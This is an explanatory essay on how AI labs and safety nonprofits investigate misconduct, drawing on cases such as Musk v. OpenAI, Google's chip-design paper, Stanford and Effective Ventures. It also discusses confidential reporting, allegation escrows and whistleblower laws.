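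Musk wanted to keep WilmerHale's findings out of the trial, partly because he thought OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the matter. But she barred defense witnesses from testifying that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied. OpenAI could not "bolster its position" by describing the investigation's scope or nature, because that would require a small trial about the investigation. A court may give no weight to a review if the company withholds the evidence behind it.

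Former director Toner testified about a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight, and said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that another former director who had voted to remove Altman testified in a recording about a "toxic culture of lying." Their testimony was sworn, but both were defending their own decision.

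The jury ruled for OpenAI on May 18, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It took less than two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the company's lawyers had argued that Musk knew of the plans for a for-profit business and sued too late, and that Musk said he would appeal. Since the case was about OpenAI's move toward profit, the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023.

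### Google's chip-design paper

In June 2021, *Nature* published a paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google on arranging the components of a computer chip. They reported that their AI system could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers on power use, performance and area. Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, and several colleagues compared the system with older methods. They argued in a draft paper that it looked much less impressive against stronger competitors.

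The New York Times reported in May 2022 that Google had declined to approve the draft for publication and had fired Chatterjee that March. The company said it had dismissed him for cause but gave no details. It stood by the *Nature* paper and said the critique had not met its standards. Goldie accused Chatterjee of a long campaign of misinformation against her and Mirhoseini. His lawyer answered that some of the paper's authors were attacking him for seeking scientific transparency.

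Google had examined the critique before rejecting it. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean wrote that an independent committee at Google had found the draft's conclusions unsupported by its experiments. Dean was a coauthor of the *Nature* paper and headed Google's AI research at the time, and Google was using the system to design its own chips. The committee's members may well have been impartial, and may have been right, but Google employed them, the authors and the critics, and decided which of their writings to make public.

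Chatterjee sued in a California court, alleging that Google had fired him for objecting to what he considered misrepresentations of the system's performance. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, but in July 2023 a judge let his whistleblower claim go forward without deciding whether it was true.

*Nature* was in a better position to judge the science. In September 2023 it attached a note warning readers that the paper's performance claims were in question and that editors were investigating. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design expert who had praised the work in the journal in 2021, retracted his commentary. A year later *Nature* removed the warning without retracting the paper and published an addendum in which the authors described their method in more detail.

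Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean wrote that *Nature*'s second review had gone entirely in their favor. They also said outside critics had handicapped the system by skipping its training on earlier chips and giving it much less computing power. Igor Markov, who worked at the chip-design software company Synopsys, published a further critique in November 2024 and still thought the original claims lacked support.

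Google did not control *Nature*'s review, which makes it more persuasive than the company's own committee. But a journal would rather not retract a prominent paper it has published, so the review was not fully independent. It also dealt only with the paper. Whether Chatterjee was right about chip design does not settle whether he lost his job for raising an honest concern or whether he treated his colleagues badly. Answering those questions would take an investigator with access to the messages, the managers and the reasons for the dismissal, and Google published no such investigation.

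### Stanford's published report

In November 2022 the Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, reported concerns about altered images in papers that Stanford University's president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, had coauthored. The trustees formed a special committee. One of its members stepped down after the newspaper reported that his investment firm had a stake in a biotechnology company Tessier-Lavigne had cofounded.

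The committee hired Mark Filip, a lawyer at Kirkland & Ellis and former federal judge, and he recruited five prominent scientists from outside Stanford. They examined twelve papers. In July 2023 Stanford published their report, which went through the evidence paper by paper.

The panel concluded that Tessier-Lavigne had not falsified data himself, had not known of any falsification at the time, and had not been reckless. It found that the most serious allegation, that a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease rested on fraud he had covered up, was mistaken. He had always denied the allegation. But the panel found that other people had apparently manipulated data in several papers on which he was a principal author, and that he had sometimes failed to correct errors decisively. He announced his resignation the day the report came out and agreed to retract or correct papers.

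Stanford's trustees hired and paid the investigators, much as OpenAI's directors did, so its arrangement had a similar weakness. Unlike OpenAI, however, Stanford published the investigators' detailed reasoning. A biologist who distrusted the trustees could look up an image, read why the panel thought somebody had altered it, and disagree. The published reasoning also protected Tessier-Lavigne, because it separated what he had done from what others in his laboratories had done. If Stanford had published only a summary concluding that his conduct "did not mandate removal," the worst allegation against him would have remained unresolved.

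This was easier because the disputed images were already in scientific journals, whereas OpenAI's directors were arguing about private conversations and company plans. Publishing the report did not make up for evidence the panel never had. The Stanford Daily reported that some people with knowledge of the 2009 paper refused to take part because the investigators would not guarantee them anonymity.

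### Choosing an investigator

| Investigator | Expertise | Cost | Secrecy | Risk of capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board committee | Knows the organization, but can rarely rerun a test | Mostly directors' time | Directors decide what to release | High if the accused helped choose the directors |
| Law firm | Interviews, documents and employment law | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | Privilege can cover the report | The firm may want more work from the client |
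| Scientific panel | Data, code and images, but seldom harassment | Modest fees, but scarce experts' time | Depends on the terms the members accept | Members may be friends or rivals of the accused |
| Shared outside body | Grows with each case | Members share it, even in quiet years | Standing rules apply to every case | Large members may threaten to leave |

Most of the law firm's fee is for reading documents. At 50 documents an hour, reviewing 30,000 takes 600 hours, which would cost $360,000 if the firm charges $600 an hour. A large AI company could easily afford this, but the bill could exceed a small nonprofit's annual research budget.

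The choice of investigator should depend on the kind of allegation. If a model is alleged to have been secretly trained on test questions, the lab needs engineers who can read the logs and rerun the model. A law firm without such engineers would have to pay outside experts for their opinion. If a junior engineer accuses her manager of punishing her for refusing a dinner invitation, an experienced workplace investigator will be more useful than a panel of computer scientists. If the accused is the chief executive, the investigator should be someone whom neither the chief executive nor his allies on the board can dismiss. Stanford combined a committee, a lawyer and a panel, which gave it both technical and investigative expertise at considerable expense.

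Since 2020, Swedish universities have had to refer suspected research misconduct to a national board chaired by a judge and including researchers. The university under suspicion no longer chooses who decides the case, and the board can treat similar cases alike. AI companies could set up a similar shared board by contract, with a common fund and a rule that no member may withdraw while a case against it is open.

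AI organizations would have good reasons to hesitate before joining a shared investigative body. The members would be competitors, and an investigator who sees one company's unreleased model could carry what she learned into a case at another. A body with six members and two serious cases a year would have little work for a permanent staff. It might also become too friendly with the companies that fund it. Separate security clearances for each case and long fixed terms for the body's leaders would reduce these problems but add bureaucracy. For nonprofits whose boards depend on the same few funders, a shared body independent of those funders may still be worthwhile.

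### Should the findings be public?

The argument for publishing findings is that staff, funders and governments can't sit in on an investigation, so they can judge it only by what is released. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A published finding on what the three had done, and which rule, if any, it broke, would have let outsiders weigh the company's account against the researchers'.

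Publication also makes the investigator more careful. If she knows that hostile experts will read her reasoning, she is more likely to interview difficult witnesses and less likely to cover a gap in her investigation by writing "the evidence was inconclusive." Other labs can learn from her report too. If a scoring script dropped failed tests unnoticed at one company, others using it would want to know.

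Publishing full findings can discourage witnesses, because people talk more freely when they expect privacy. A junior employee may be willing to describe her manager's behavior to an investigator but not want current and future colleagues to read her account. Full reports can also expose model designs or security flaws, and they can lead to lawsuits. A board that must publish everything may choose not to request a written report at all, which would leave a worse record than a confidential one.

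Privacy matters most for people whom the investigation clears. Suppose a colleague accuses a researcher of faking results, and the lab finds that a server error caused the discrepancy. If the lab publishes his name with a full account of the accusation, a search for him will bring up "faked results" for the rest of his career. Leaving out his name may not protect him. If the report refers to "a senior researcher on the evaluation team" and the team has only two, people who know the team will know it was one of them and may suspect the wrong one.

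The federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) publishes summaries that name researchers it has found responsible for misconduct, but does not announce the names of those it has cleared. That is a sensible default for accusations that stayed private. It works badly once an accusation is public, because people who heard the accusation don't learn that the person was cleared. Someone cleared of a public accusation should be able to require the lab to publish the result, with enough reasoning to make it believable. The lab should still protect the accuser, who may have reported an honest suspicion that turned out to be wrong.

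Secrecy is hardest to justify when senior people are accused of misusing their position. A chief executive who allegedly misled the board about safety tests has a weaker claim to privacy about those tests than an analyst has about a quarrel with a colleague, and the public has more at stake in the executive's case. The report can still omit medical details, witnesses' names and technical secrets while stating what the investigation found.

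Whatever an investigation finds, the lab can disclose who hired the investigator, which questions she must answer, who will receive her report and who will decide. It can do this before or during a publicly known case, and afterward it can publish her answer to each question. The investigator should write that summary herself, or at least confirm in writing that it represents her findings fairly, because a company summarizing its own investigation can leave out the question people most wanted answered. To keep privilege over her legal advice, the lab could have her put the factual findings in a separate document written for publication from the start. Its lawyers would need to plan this before the first interview, since a court may not accept a division made later.

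## Who has authority to investigate in safety nonprofits

Authority to investigate is the power to require answers, see records and impose consequences. Hiring a good investigator does not by itself oblige anyone to talk to her. An employer normally has all three powers over its own staff. It can require employees to answer questions or lose their jobs, read records on the laptops and message accounts it owns, and discipline employees. It has little power over anyone else unless they have agreed to cooperate.

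In AI safety, a researcher may work for one small charity, rent a desk from another, attend a third's retreats and share a house with people from all of them. Complaints can then easily fall outside any one organization's authority.

### Complaints that cross organizations

Suppose a researcher at one charity says that a program manager at another kept propositioning her at a retreat that a third charity ran.

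| Who | Require answers | See records | Impose consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His employer | From him only | Its own files and messages | Anything up to dismissal |
| Her employer | From her only | Its own files and messages | None on him, though it can protect her |
| Retreat organizer | From neither, but it can turn away anyone who won't answer | Bookings and event messages | A ban from its events |
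| Funder | Only under a grant agreement | Only under a grant agreement | Refusing or ending grants |

If these organizations don't share what they know, each may reasonably decide that it has too little evidence to act.

A shared house is harder still, because there may be no employer. The housemates can ask the accused to leave, but if he holds the lease, they may have to move instead. The police can investigate a possible crime, but much misconduct is not criminal, and many accusers don't want a criminal case.

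A charity has formal authority over an accused board member, but the staff who would have to exercise it report to a chief executive whom that member helps appoint and can help fire.

### The complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt

Effective Ventures (EV) was a pair of linked charities, one British and one American. They housed projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and supplies many AI safety nonprofits with staff and money. One project was the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and has a community health team that takes reports about people's behavior throughout the movement.

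In 2021 a woman told Julia Wise, a member of that team, about her experience with Owen Cotton-Barratt several years earlier. Time magazine later published her account without naming him. She said he had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she was surprised to be expected to stay in his home, and that he made a sexual remark when she arrived. Cotton-Barratt was a researcher at the time and did not work for the organization that was interviewing her. He joined the board of EV's British charity in 2020.

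Wise followed the woman's wishes. She spoke to Cotton-Barratt and warned several of his colleagues, who could then step in if something similar happened. The researchers he mentored got an email inviting them to bring any concerns to Wise. Cotton-Barratt apologized to the woman, who told Wise that she felt relieved and appreciated the help.

That seems to have supported one person well, but it was not an investigation of a trustee. By early 2023 Wise knew of four situations. She had heard about one from a third party, one from the woman in the Time article, and one by asking another woman on a hunch. Cotton-Barratt had told her about the last himself, a few months before the article. She did not contact the woman involved, which she later called a mistake. Wise was also his friend. She had told the first woman this, and they went ahead because neither could think of a better option.

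Two members of EV's boards, Nicole Ross (Wise's manager) and Toby Ord, had heard part of this. Ord was a trustee of the British charity in 2021, but Wise spoke to him as Cotton-Barratt's colleague at an Oxford research institute, and they discussed how to reduce the risk there. Wise told the full boards on February 3, 2023, after the article appeared. Cotton-Barratt resigned on February 11. The British charity's four remaining trustees, including Zabel and Beckstead, said in a joint statement that his account differed from Time's "in scope and emphasis" but that he believed he had made significant mistakes. He has said that he and the woman were friends who spoke unusually frankly, including about sex, and that he failed to see how his age and standing put pressure on her.

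The boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to examine his conduct and the team's response. EV's main contact for the investigation was Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the American charity, according to *Community Health & Special Projects*, an update from the team. The lawyers read messages from the time and interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women whom Wise knew to have had relevant dealings with him. The interviews were voluntary. Selecting the women this way could have missed anyone who had never approached Wise.

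The boards published their conclusions in 2024, in Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, sometimes after Wise had told him his behavior was inappropriate. They also found that in at least one case he had continued unwanted attempts at contact after being asked to stop. They banned him from EV's activities for two years.

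Cotton-Barratt replied that the overall impression was "broadly accurate," that he deeply regretted his actions and that he would abide by the restrictions. But he had told the boards that the finding about unwanted contact confused him, and a commenter wrote that his longer response mentions written evidence against it. To protect the women's anonymity, Effective Ventures showed the investigators' report only to the boards and their lawyers, and gave him a draft of the public post instead. If he had received a version of the report with the names removed, the investigators could have checked his evidence before the boards made their finding.

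The boards also concluded that the community health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. The team had no formal way for Wise to hand over a case about a friend, no clear policy on when to tell the boards, and few checks on her decisions. The boards considered disciplining team members but decided against it. They had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise's response, but thought the appearance of bias had undermined her work.

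### Nine months without an investigation

In a later case, CEA had all the authority it needed because the accuser and the accused both worked there. Frances, a former employee, describes the case in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* (2026). In November 2024, a colleague sent managers a document that included an account of her rape, which had happened outside work and did not involve him. The recipients included Robinson, by then the chief executive. Frances learned of the document informally and contacted the community health team. As she understands it, the team tried to step in, and CEA said the team should not get involved in a human resources matter.

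CEA began investigating only in August 2025, when Frances went to its legal team. Outside lawyers found that the document was harassment. She resigned and appealed to the board, whose investigator found sexual harassment under British equality law and wrote that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Frances, CEA's lawyers told her that the colleague said he had been exploring whether to keep working there. He has since left.

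Robinson apologized publicly and said CEA should have acted sooner, without waiting for her. He explained that the colleague had submitted the document as a complaint about someone's behavior, so staff focused on assessing the colleague's concerns and keeping them confidential. Even if that explains the delay, the people who could have ordered an investigation had all read the document and had reason not to want one. A charity's policy should therefore specify who must open a case when the chief executive is among those who failed to act.

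### The Center for Applied Rationality's panel

In 2017 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, tried giving complaints to a separate panel. It appointed three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to hear disputes among its alumni and advise on who could attend its events.

In January 2018, a woman told the panel that her former partner, who had attended and helped at CFAR events, had abused her. In April, the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. That September, three people published allegations against him online. CFAR banned him provisionally and disbanded the panel.

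According to CFAR's 2019 account, a panel left abuse allegations against a man out of its report for privacy reasons, so the CFAR leaders deciding the case did not know that anyone had alleged abuse. The report largely repeated the man's own descriptions of himself, which the leaders admitted they should have noticed. The panel had no policy on when to contact other former partners to check for a pattern, and CFAR had not made sure that the panel researched how to investigate abuse. Some CFAR employees were also the man's friends.

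According to CFAR's first statement, in September 2018, the panel emailed a number of people about its investigation and included the accuser's name. It also wrongly said that the published allegations contained nothing new, and presented its advice on event access as more like a verdict on the accused. But the panel had considered only whether CFAR should ban him on the information available, and it could not require anyone to answer questions. A recommendation against a ban could mean that the allegations were false, that the evidence was too weak, or that the panel had not investigated thoroughly.

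CFAR said that the provisional ban was "not a statement of judgment" and would last until the recommendation could be revisited under an improved process. The 2019 account calls the allegations credible but describes no such process and omits the man's response. CFAR was right to admit its mistakes in detail, but its public endorsement of serious allegations against a named person is harder to defend because it did not explain how it had tested them.

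### Supporting, advising and judging

Small teams often do three jobs that need different loyalties. Someone supporting an accuser should be on her side and usually follow her wishes. A confidential adviser keeps the secrets of anyone who confides in her, including people who have behaved badly. A judge owes both sides a hearing and has to show the accused the evidence.

CEA's community health team listens to people who report harm, talks to those who caused it and keeps some of them out of events, according to CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In *Contact people for the EA community*, one of the team's contact people describes an approach from social work, "focused not on blame or punishment" but on reducing future harm and finding people support. This is a reasonable way to help people, but an accuser who wants a finding, or an accused person who wants to clear their name, needs a different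 process.

The roles conflict most over confidentiality. Under CEA's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), the team may ask an accuser whether it can do more to prevent further problems, but will generally do nothing more if she refuses. This respects her choice but may leave others unprotected. If the team instead acts on her allegation without telling the accused what she said, he can't respond to it.

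CEA gives an invented example in which Ben privately tells the team that he lied on a grant application to another organization. The team talks to him but takes no other action, because he is its only source. If a coworker later reports the same lie, the team may keep Ben out of conferences. But it cannot judge the coworker's report with an open mind, because Ben has already admitted the lie.

One advantage of combining the roles is that a single team can spot a pattern. But Cotton-Barratt told Wise about the last situation himself, and he might have kept quiet if he had expected her to decide his punishment. After his case, the team began putting more than one person on most cases and building a system to flag repeat complaints about the same person. Those changes should catch more patterns, but they don't separate the adviser from the judge. A ten-person charity can separate the roles cheaply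 by asking someone at another charity to be the listener and giving that person no part in decisions.

### Bans without a hearing

Critics of informal bodies object that they punish people without due process. The accused may not know who complained or what the complaint said, usually has no independent appeal, and may be judged by friends or rivals. In a field this small, a ban can also spread. CEA has listed telling other groups and organizations about a problem as one of its community health team's tasks. If four organizers copy a fifth one's ban, a single decision has shut the accused out of much of the profession, and each organizer may take the others' bans as confirmation.

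Declining to act is also a decision, because an event organizer must either admit the accused or turn him away, and people will draw conclusions from either choice. CFAR thought its panel's advice could have led people to trust an accused man more, because an impartial group seemed to have exonerated him. He attended at least two parties after CFAR workshops while the complaint was pending or after the panel had rejected a ban. If no body can hear a complaint, accusers may also make their accusations online, as in the disputed case of the nonprofit Nonlinear.

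This reply justifies deciding on weak evidence, but not announcing guilt. An organizer can keep someone out of a residential retreat because of a credible complaint without first finding that he did anything wrong, just as a lab can suspend someone's access to files, though he should still get a chance to answer. An organizer who hears that someone else has imposed a ban should ask what evidence supports it before copying it.

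### Remedies for a ten-person charity

The most useful step is to choose an outside investigator before there is a case and write her authority into contracts. Staff, directors and contractors would agree to answer her questions and hand over relevant work messages. People who register for events would agree that they may lose access if they refuse to cooperate. Charities that share an office could each give the same investigator authority over their own people, so that she could question both sides. She still could not compel someone outside these agreements, such as a former housemate, to talk. At $300 an hour, a 50-hour case would cost $15,000, which most charities of this size could afford, though with difficulty.

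The charity needs a rule for complaints about directors that leaves little to judgment. Anyone at the charity who hears a serious complaint about a director, in whatever capacity, would have to pass it to a named director within three working days, or to the outside investigator if the named director is the accused or his friend. Under this rule, Ord would have had to treat what he learned at the research institute as a matter for EV's board. The accused director would not see the board's papers on the case or vote on it. Under CEA's current, looser policy on complaints about EV's leaders, the team consults CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, which may include hiring an outsider for a second opinion.

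Mandatory reporting will put off some accusers, so the charity has to explain the rule before they confide in anyone. CEA warns people that it may have to pass on serious complaints about anyone who works for EV. Before deciding how much to say, an accuser can email an assistant only a name to find out whether that person works for EV.

Funders can make such rules a condition of a grant, for example by requiring the charity to name an investigator, cooperate with the investigation and report any finding against a director. This gives a small board a strong reason to comply. But a funder should avoid judging cases itself, because it may fund both the accuser and the accused, and because a researcher whose applications keep failing may never learn that a rumor is the reason. EV's boards were fairly open about this. They announced that projects must flag any grant application from Cotton-Barratt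 during his ban and that the boards might veto it, depending on the grant's risks.

The ban is a fair model for event organizers. It had a published end date, February 11, 2025, and Effective Ventures (EV) counted it from his resignation, so it included the time CEA had already kept him out of events. He could still post on the movement's online forum and visit a shared office for a specific meeting. After the ban, he would need training on sexual misconduct before attending any event, and the boards' permission to attend overnight ones. The main weakness was that he would have to appeal to the boards that had banned him. The ban also applied to EV's projects only while they belonged to EV, and they were already becoming separate organizations.

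Organizers don't always set such limits. In 2026 Manifund, a charitable funding platform, hired Caroline Ellison, who had been imprisoned for her part in the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Robinson wrote that "nobody runs EA, including CEA," but that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events, "for the foreseeable future." CEA can choose its exhibitors, and the dispute concerned a hiring decision, not a new allegation of misconduct. But Manifund would find it easier to respond if CEA had set a review date or said what would change its mind.

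A charity can also report to its regulator. In England and Wales, trustees should immediately report any actual or alleged event that causes or risks significant harm to people who come into contact with the charity through its work. EV's trustees did so on February 12, 2023, the day after Cotton-Barratt resigned. The regulator was already investigating the British charity over its links to FTX. Unlike Herbert Smith Freehills, the regulator had legal powers to obtain information and documents, and the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) says that the inquiry used them several times with the trustees and others.

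A regulator, however, mainly examines how the trustees behaved and seldom settles what happened between two people. The Charity Commission praised the trustees' response and advised them on safeguarding. It referred to an "isolated serious incident," although the boards had found inappropriate advances on multiple occasions; it may have counted only incidents within the charity. Effective Ventures (2024) then announced that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing," but the Commission's report also listed weaknesses in how the charity had managed conflicts of interest and money. Reporting to the regulator is still worthwhile for a small charity because it creates a dated record of what the trustees knew, making it harder for them to ignore a complaint.

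## Confidential and anonymous reporting

Even an investigator with authority over every employee and every record can miss misconduct if nobody reports it. The person who knows about it may be a junior engineer whose manager writes her performance reviews. Organizations try to reassure such people by promising to protect their names, but confidentiality and anonymity are different promises, and an accuser who confuses them can get hurt.

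### Who knows the accuser's name

A report is confidential if some people know who made it and have agreed not to tell others. It is anonymous if nobody handling the case knows. An engineer who tells a compliance officer in person that her team lead hid eleven test scores has made a confidential report. If she types the same words into a web form that doesn't ask for her name, her report is anonymous.

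An accuser who gives her name in confidence is easier to help than an anonymous one. The investigator can interview her, judge how well she remembers events, and check six months later whether her manager has retaliated, for example by cutting her bonus. The investigator can't make that check without knowing who she is. But everyone who knows her name might reveal it. Suppose a compliance officer, an investigator, a lawyer, a human resources manager and the deciding official all know it, and each has a 5 percent chance of revealing it. If those chances are independent, the 
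chance that at least one of them reveals it is about 23 percent.

Section 93.106 of the federal research-misconduct rule requires institutions to limit disclosure of the names of accusers, accused people and witnesses, as far as possible, to those who need to know. The institution decides who needs to know, and may include journals, coauthors and collaborating universities. The limit must be consistent with a thorough and fair proceeding, and it ends once the institution makes its final determination. HHS proposed more detailed confidentiality duties but left the details to institutions after they objected. It also dropped a proposal to require transcripts of early-stage interviews, because commenters thought the transcripts could discourage people from reporting.

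An accuser who asks whether her name will stay secret should therefore be told that it will, as far as possible, until the case ends. An AI lab that copies the rule could promise more, such as to keep protecting her name after a finding unless she agrees otherwise.

### Good faith

Organizations usually protect only accusers who act in good faith. Section 93.214 of the federal rule defines good faith as a reasonable belief that the allegation is true, based on what the accuser knew at the time. An accuser does not act in good faith if she knows of, or recklessly disregards, information that would negate the allegation.

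Suppose an engineer sees that her team ran a safety test twelve times and reported only the lowest score. She reports the team lead, and a month later a programmer shows that a software bug caused the other eleven scores. She was wrong, but she acted in good faith, which depends on what she believed and knew when she made the report. She would not have acted in good faith if the team lead had already shown her proof of the bug and she had left it out. She can report in good faith even if she dislikes the team lead intensely.

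A failed allegation is not evidence of bad faith. Under the preponderance standard, an allegation that is 45 percent likely to be true fails, but making it may have been reasonable. If a lab disciplined every accuser whose allegation failed, people would soon report misconduct only when they had overwhelming evidence.

The same section applies to the committee members who run the case. They act in good faith if they carry out their duties honestly and impartially and don't let a conflict of interest influence them.

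### How two-way anonymous channels work

An investigator can't reply to an anonymous note pushed under a door. If the writer reports only that "the March numbers are wrong," the investigator can't ask which numbers.

A two-way channel lets an investigator question an accuser without learning her name. Typically, an outside company runs a website that gives the accuser a case number and a password when she files her report. She logs in a few days later to read and answer the investigator's questions. He can ask which test set she means, warn her that his next step might reveal who she is, or invite her to identify herself later.

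An anonymous reporting website hides an employee's name, but the details she reports may still identify her. Her employer may also have a record that her work laptop visited the site, and a document she uploads may contain her username in its properties. She would be safer using her own device at home and describing a document instead of attaching it.

### Three readers of a training log

The evidence quoted in an anonymous complaint can help identify who wrote it. Suppose a complaint at a 200-person lab accuses a team lead and quotes a training log showing that a new model learned from a benchmark's answers. If server records show that only three other people opened the log, anyone who reads both the complaint and the records can narrow the possible writers to those three, unless one of them told somebody else about the log.

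The lead may be able to narrow it further. If one of the three objected to the training run in a meeting, he might think her four times as likely as either of the others to have complained, which makes her probability 4 in 6, or 67 percent. If he then remembers that one of the others was on a long flight when the complaint arrived, her probability rises to 4 in 5, or 80 percent. He may also be wrong and blame somebody who never complained.

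The accuser could leave out the quotation and write only that the model had seen the test questions. More people could have known that, including anyone who noticed a suspicious score. But a vague complaint may not get past the first assessment, and the details that make a complaint worth investigating often identify the accuser.

The investigator has to provide some of this protection. He can request the logs of every model trained that quarter, so that the request doesn't reveal which run is under investigation. He can also describe the allegation to the lead without sharing the complaint itself. A lab can prepare in advance by having more people read logs routinely. If twelve other people had read the log in a monthly review, someone reading the complaint could narrow its author down only to fifteen people.

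### When the accused asks who complained

A fair procedure lets the accused see the evidence against them, but that may be impossible without revealing who supplied it.

| Approach | What the accused sees | What he loses | Best suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the complaint as a lead | Every record and statement behind the finding | The accuser's name | Falsified data and leaked files |
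| Summarize the accuser's statement | The substance, without identifying details | Details he might have disproved | Behavior that several people witnessed |
| Have a neutral person question her | Her answers, edited to protect her | The chance to explain why she might be mistaken or lying | A serious case with one frightened witness |
| Name her, with her consent | Everything | Nothing | Private conversations between two people |

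When possible, the best option is to treat the complaint as a lead to other evidence. In the training-log case, whether the log contains the test questions doesn't depend on the accuser's honesty. The investigator can give the accused the log, the version history and the messages, and base the finding on them alone, so the accused loses very little by not knowing who complained.

An investigator can't hide the accuser's identity from the accused when the accuser's memory is the evidence. If an engineer says that her manager took her off a project because she declined his dinner invitation, the manager can identify her from the allegation. The investigator should tell her this at the start and offer her protection, such as a different supervisor while the case is open.

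Summarizing an allegation to protect the reporter's identity can remove details the accused needs to rebut it. Suppose a researcher reports that her manager screamed at her in a meeting room on May 14, and the investigator tells him only that "a colleague reports shouting in the spring." If the manager was in Tokyo that day, he could disprove the allegation with a boarding pass, but he hasn't been told the date. Investigators therefore have to check dates and places themselves before removing them.

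A neutral questioner faces a similar difficulty. British courts use a version of this approach in some national security cases, where a lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and challenges it for a person who isn't allowed to see it. The advocate generally can't discuss the secret evidence with that person afterward, so the advocate may never learn the fact that would refute it. A lab that used a neutral questioner could at least ask the accused beforehand to list colleagues with a reason to harm him.

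An anonymous statement should be enough to open a case or justify a small precaution, such as making the lead's access to the logs read-only. It should not support a finding by itself, because nobody has been able to test it. If the accuser won't be named and no other evidence turns up, the lab should close the case without a finding and keep the statement on file in case somebody else makes a similar report.

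### Information escrow

Many people would accuse a powerful colleague if they knew they were not the only one. The first to speak takes the risk alone, which *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) calls the first-mover disadvantage. The paper proposes leaving the accusation with an intermediary, who forwards it only under conditions the accuser set in advance. For example, she could have her complaint released only if a second person accuses the same colleague. Until then, neither her employer nor the accused would know it existed.

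*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that 13 American universities with more than 100,000 students used Callisto, an allegation escrow for reporting sexual assault. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report the assault as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. People who visit a reporting site are probably more inclined to report anyway, so the escrow may have caused only part of the difference.

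An escrow is most useful against someone with many victims. Suppose a manager has harassed four engineers, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting him openly. The lab will hear from at least one of them 34 percent of the time. If an escrow that releases reports only after two people have named him raises each engineer's chance of filing to 40 percent, at least two will file 52 percent of the time. With only two victims, the lab would receive an open report 19 percent of the time, but both would file in the escrow only 16 percent of the time. With one victim, the escrow would never release the report. These figures are invented and assume that the engineers decide independently and that nobody who uses the escrow also reports openly, but they show how an escrow could hide some cases that the lab would otherwise have learned about.

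Matched reports are also better evidence, provided that the accusers hadn't talked beforehand. But a threshold of two does not suit everyone. Arun and colleagues suggest that somebody accusing an employer or a government might want 50 others beside her, and they designed a system in which each accuser chooses the minimum number of reports, including her own, that must be released together. If three people accuse the same executive and choose thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, the system releases nothing, because releasing the first two reports would expose the second accuser with only one other person. If a fourth accuser chooses 3, the system releases the reports with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 together and keeps the remaining one sealed.

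The accused could file a fake report against himself to find out whether anyone has complained. The design discourages this by tying each report to a verified identity, so that any match would send his own name to the authorities along with the genuine accuser's. The intermediary might also leak the reports or give in to pressure from an executive. To guard against this, the design splits each report cryptographically among several independent organizations, so that no group of fewer than half of them can read it. The recommended practice is for everyone to register when they join the organization, since signing up the week after an incident would be a clue.

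An escrow that matches reports about the same person would rarely produce a match at a nonprofit with 40 staff. An escrow shared by many AI organizations would produce more, particularly about people who move between them, but the organizations would need to agree on a recipient with the authority to investigate.

Escrow is a poor tool for urgent safety problems. If a vice president has cut outside testing from four weeks to four days, an engineer who waits for a second accuser may still be waiting when the model launches. Evidence can also disappear during the wait, for example if the lab deletes logs after 30 days. An escrow system should let the accuser release her own report at any time, and should prompt her to note where the records are while they still exist.

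### Channels the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to provide an internal channel through which employees can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

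The channel is for "covered employees," whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. A data engineer who happens to find test questions in the training data would probably fall outside the definition, and inflating a benchmark score seldom poses a catastrophic risk. The act does not cover harassment.

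The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers many more people and subjects, but it is limited to breaches of EU law in listed areas. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel and choose an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Nobody may reveal the accuser's identity to anyone but authorized staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it for an official investigation or a court case. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports. The accused keeps the right to be heard and to see his file, and his name must stay confidential during the investigation.

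### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced a version from October 2024, offers staff several ways to report misconduct, including a manager, the legal department and an anonymous Integrity Line that accepts spoken or written reports. OpenAI states that it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous accuser. If investigators want to meet her, they ask through the Integrity Line, and she can refuse.

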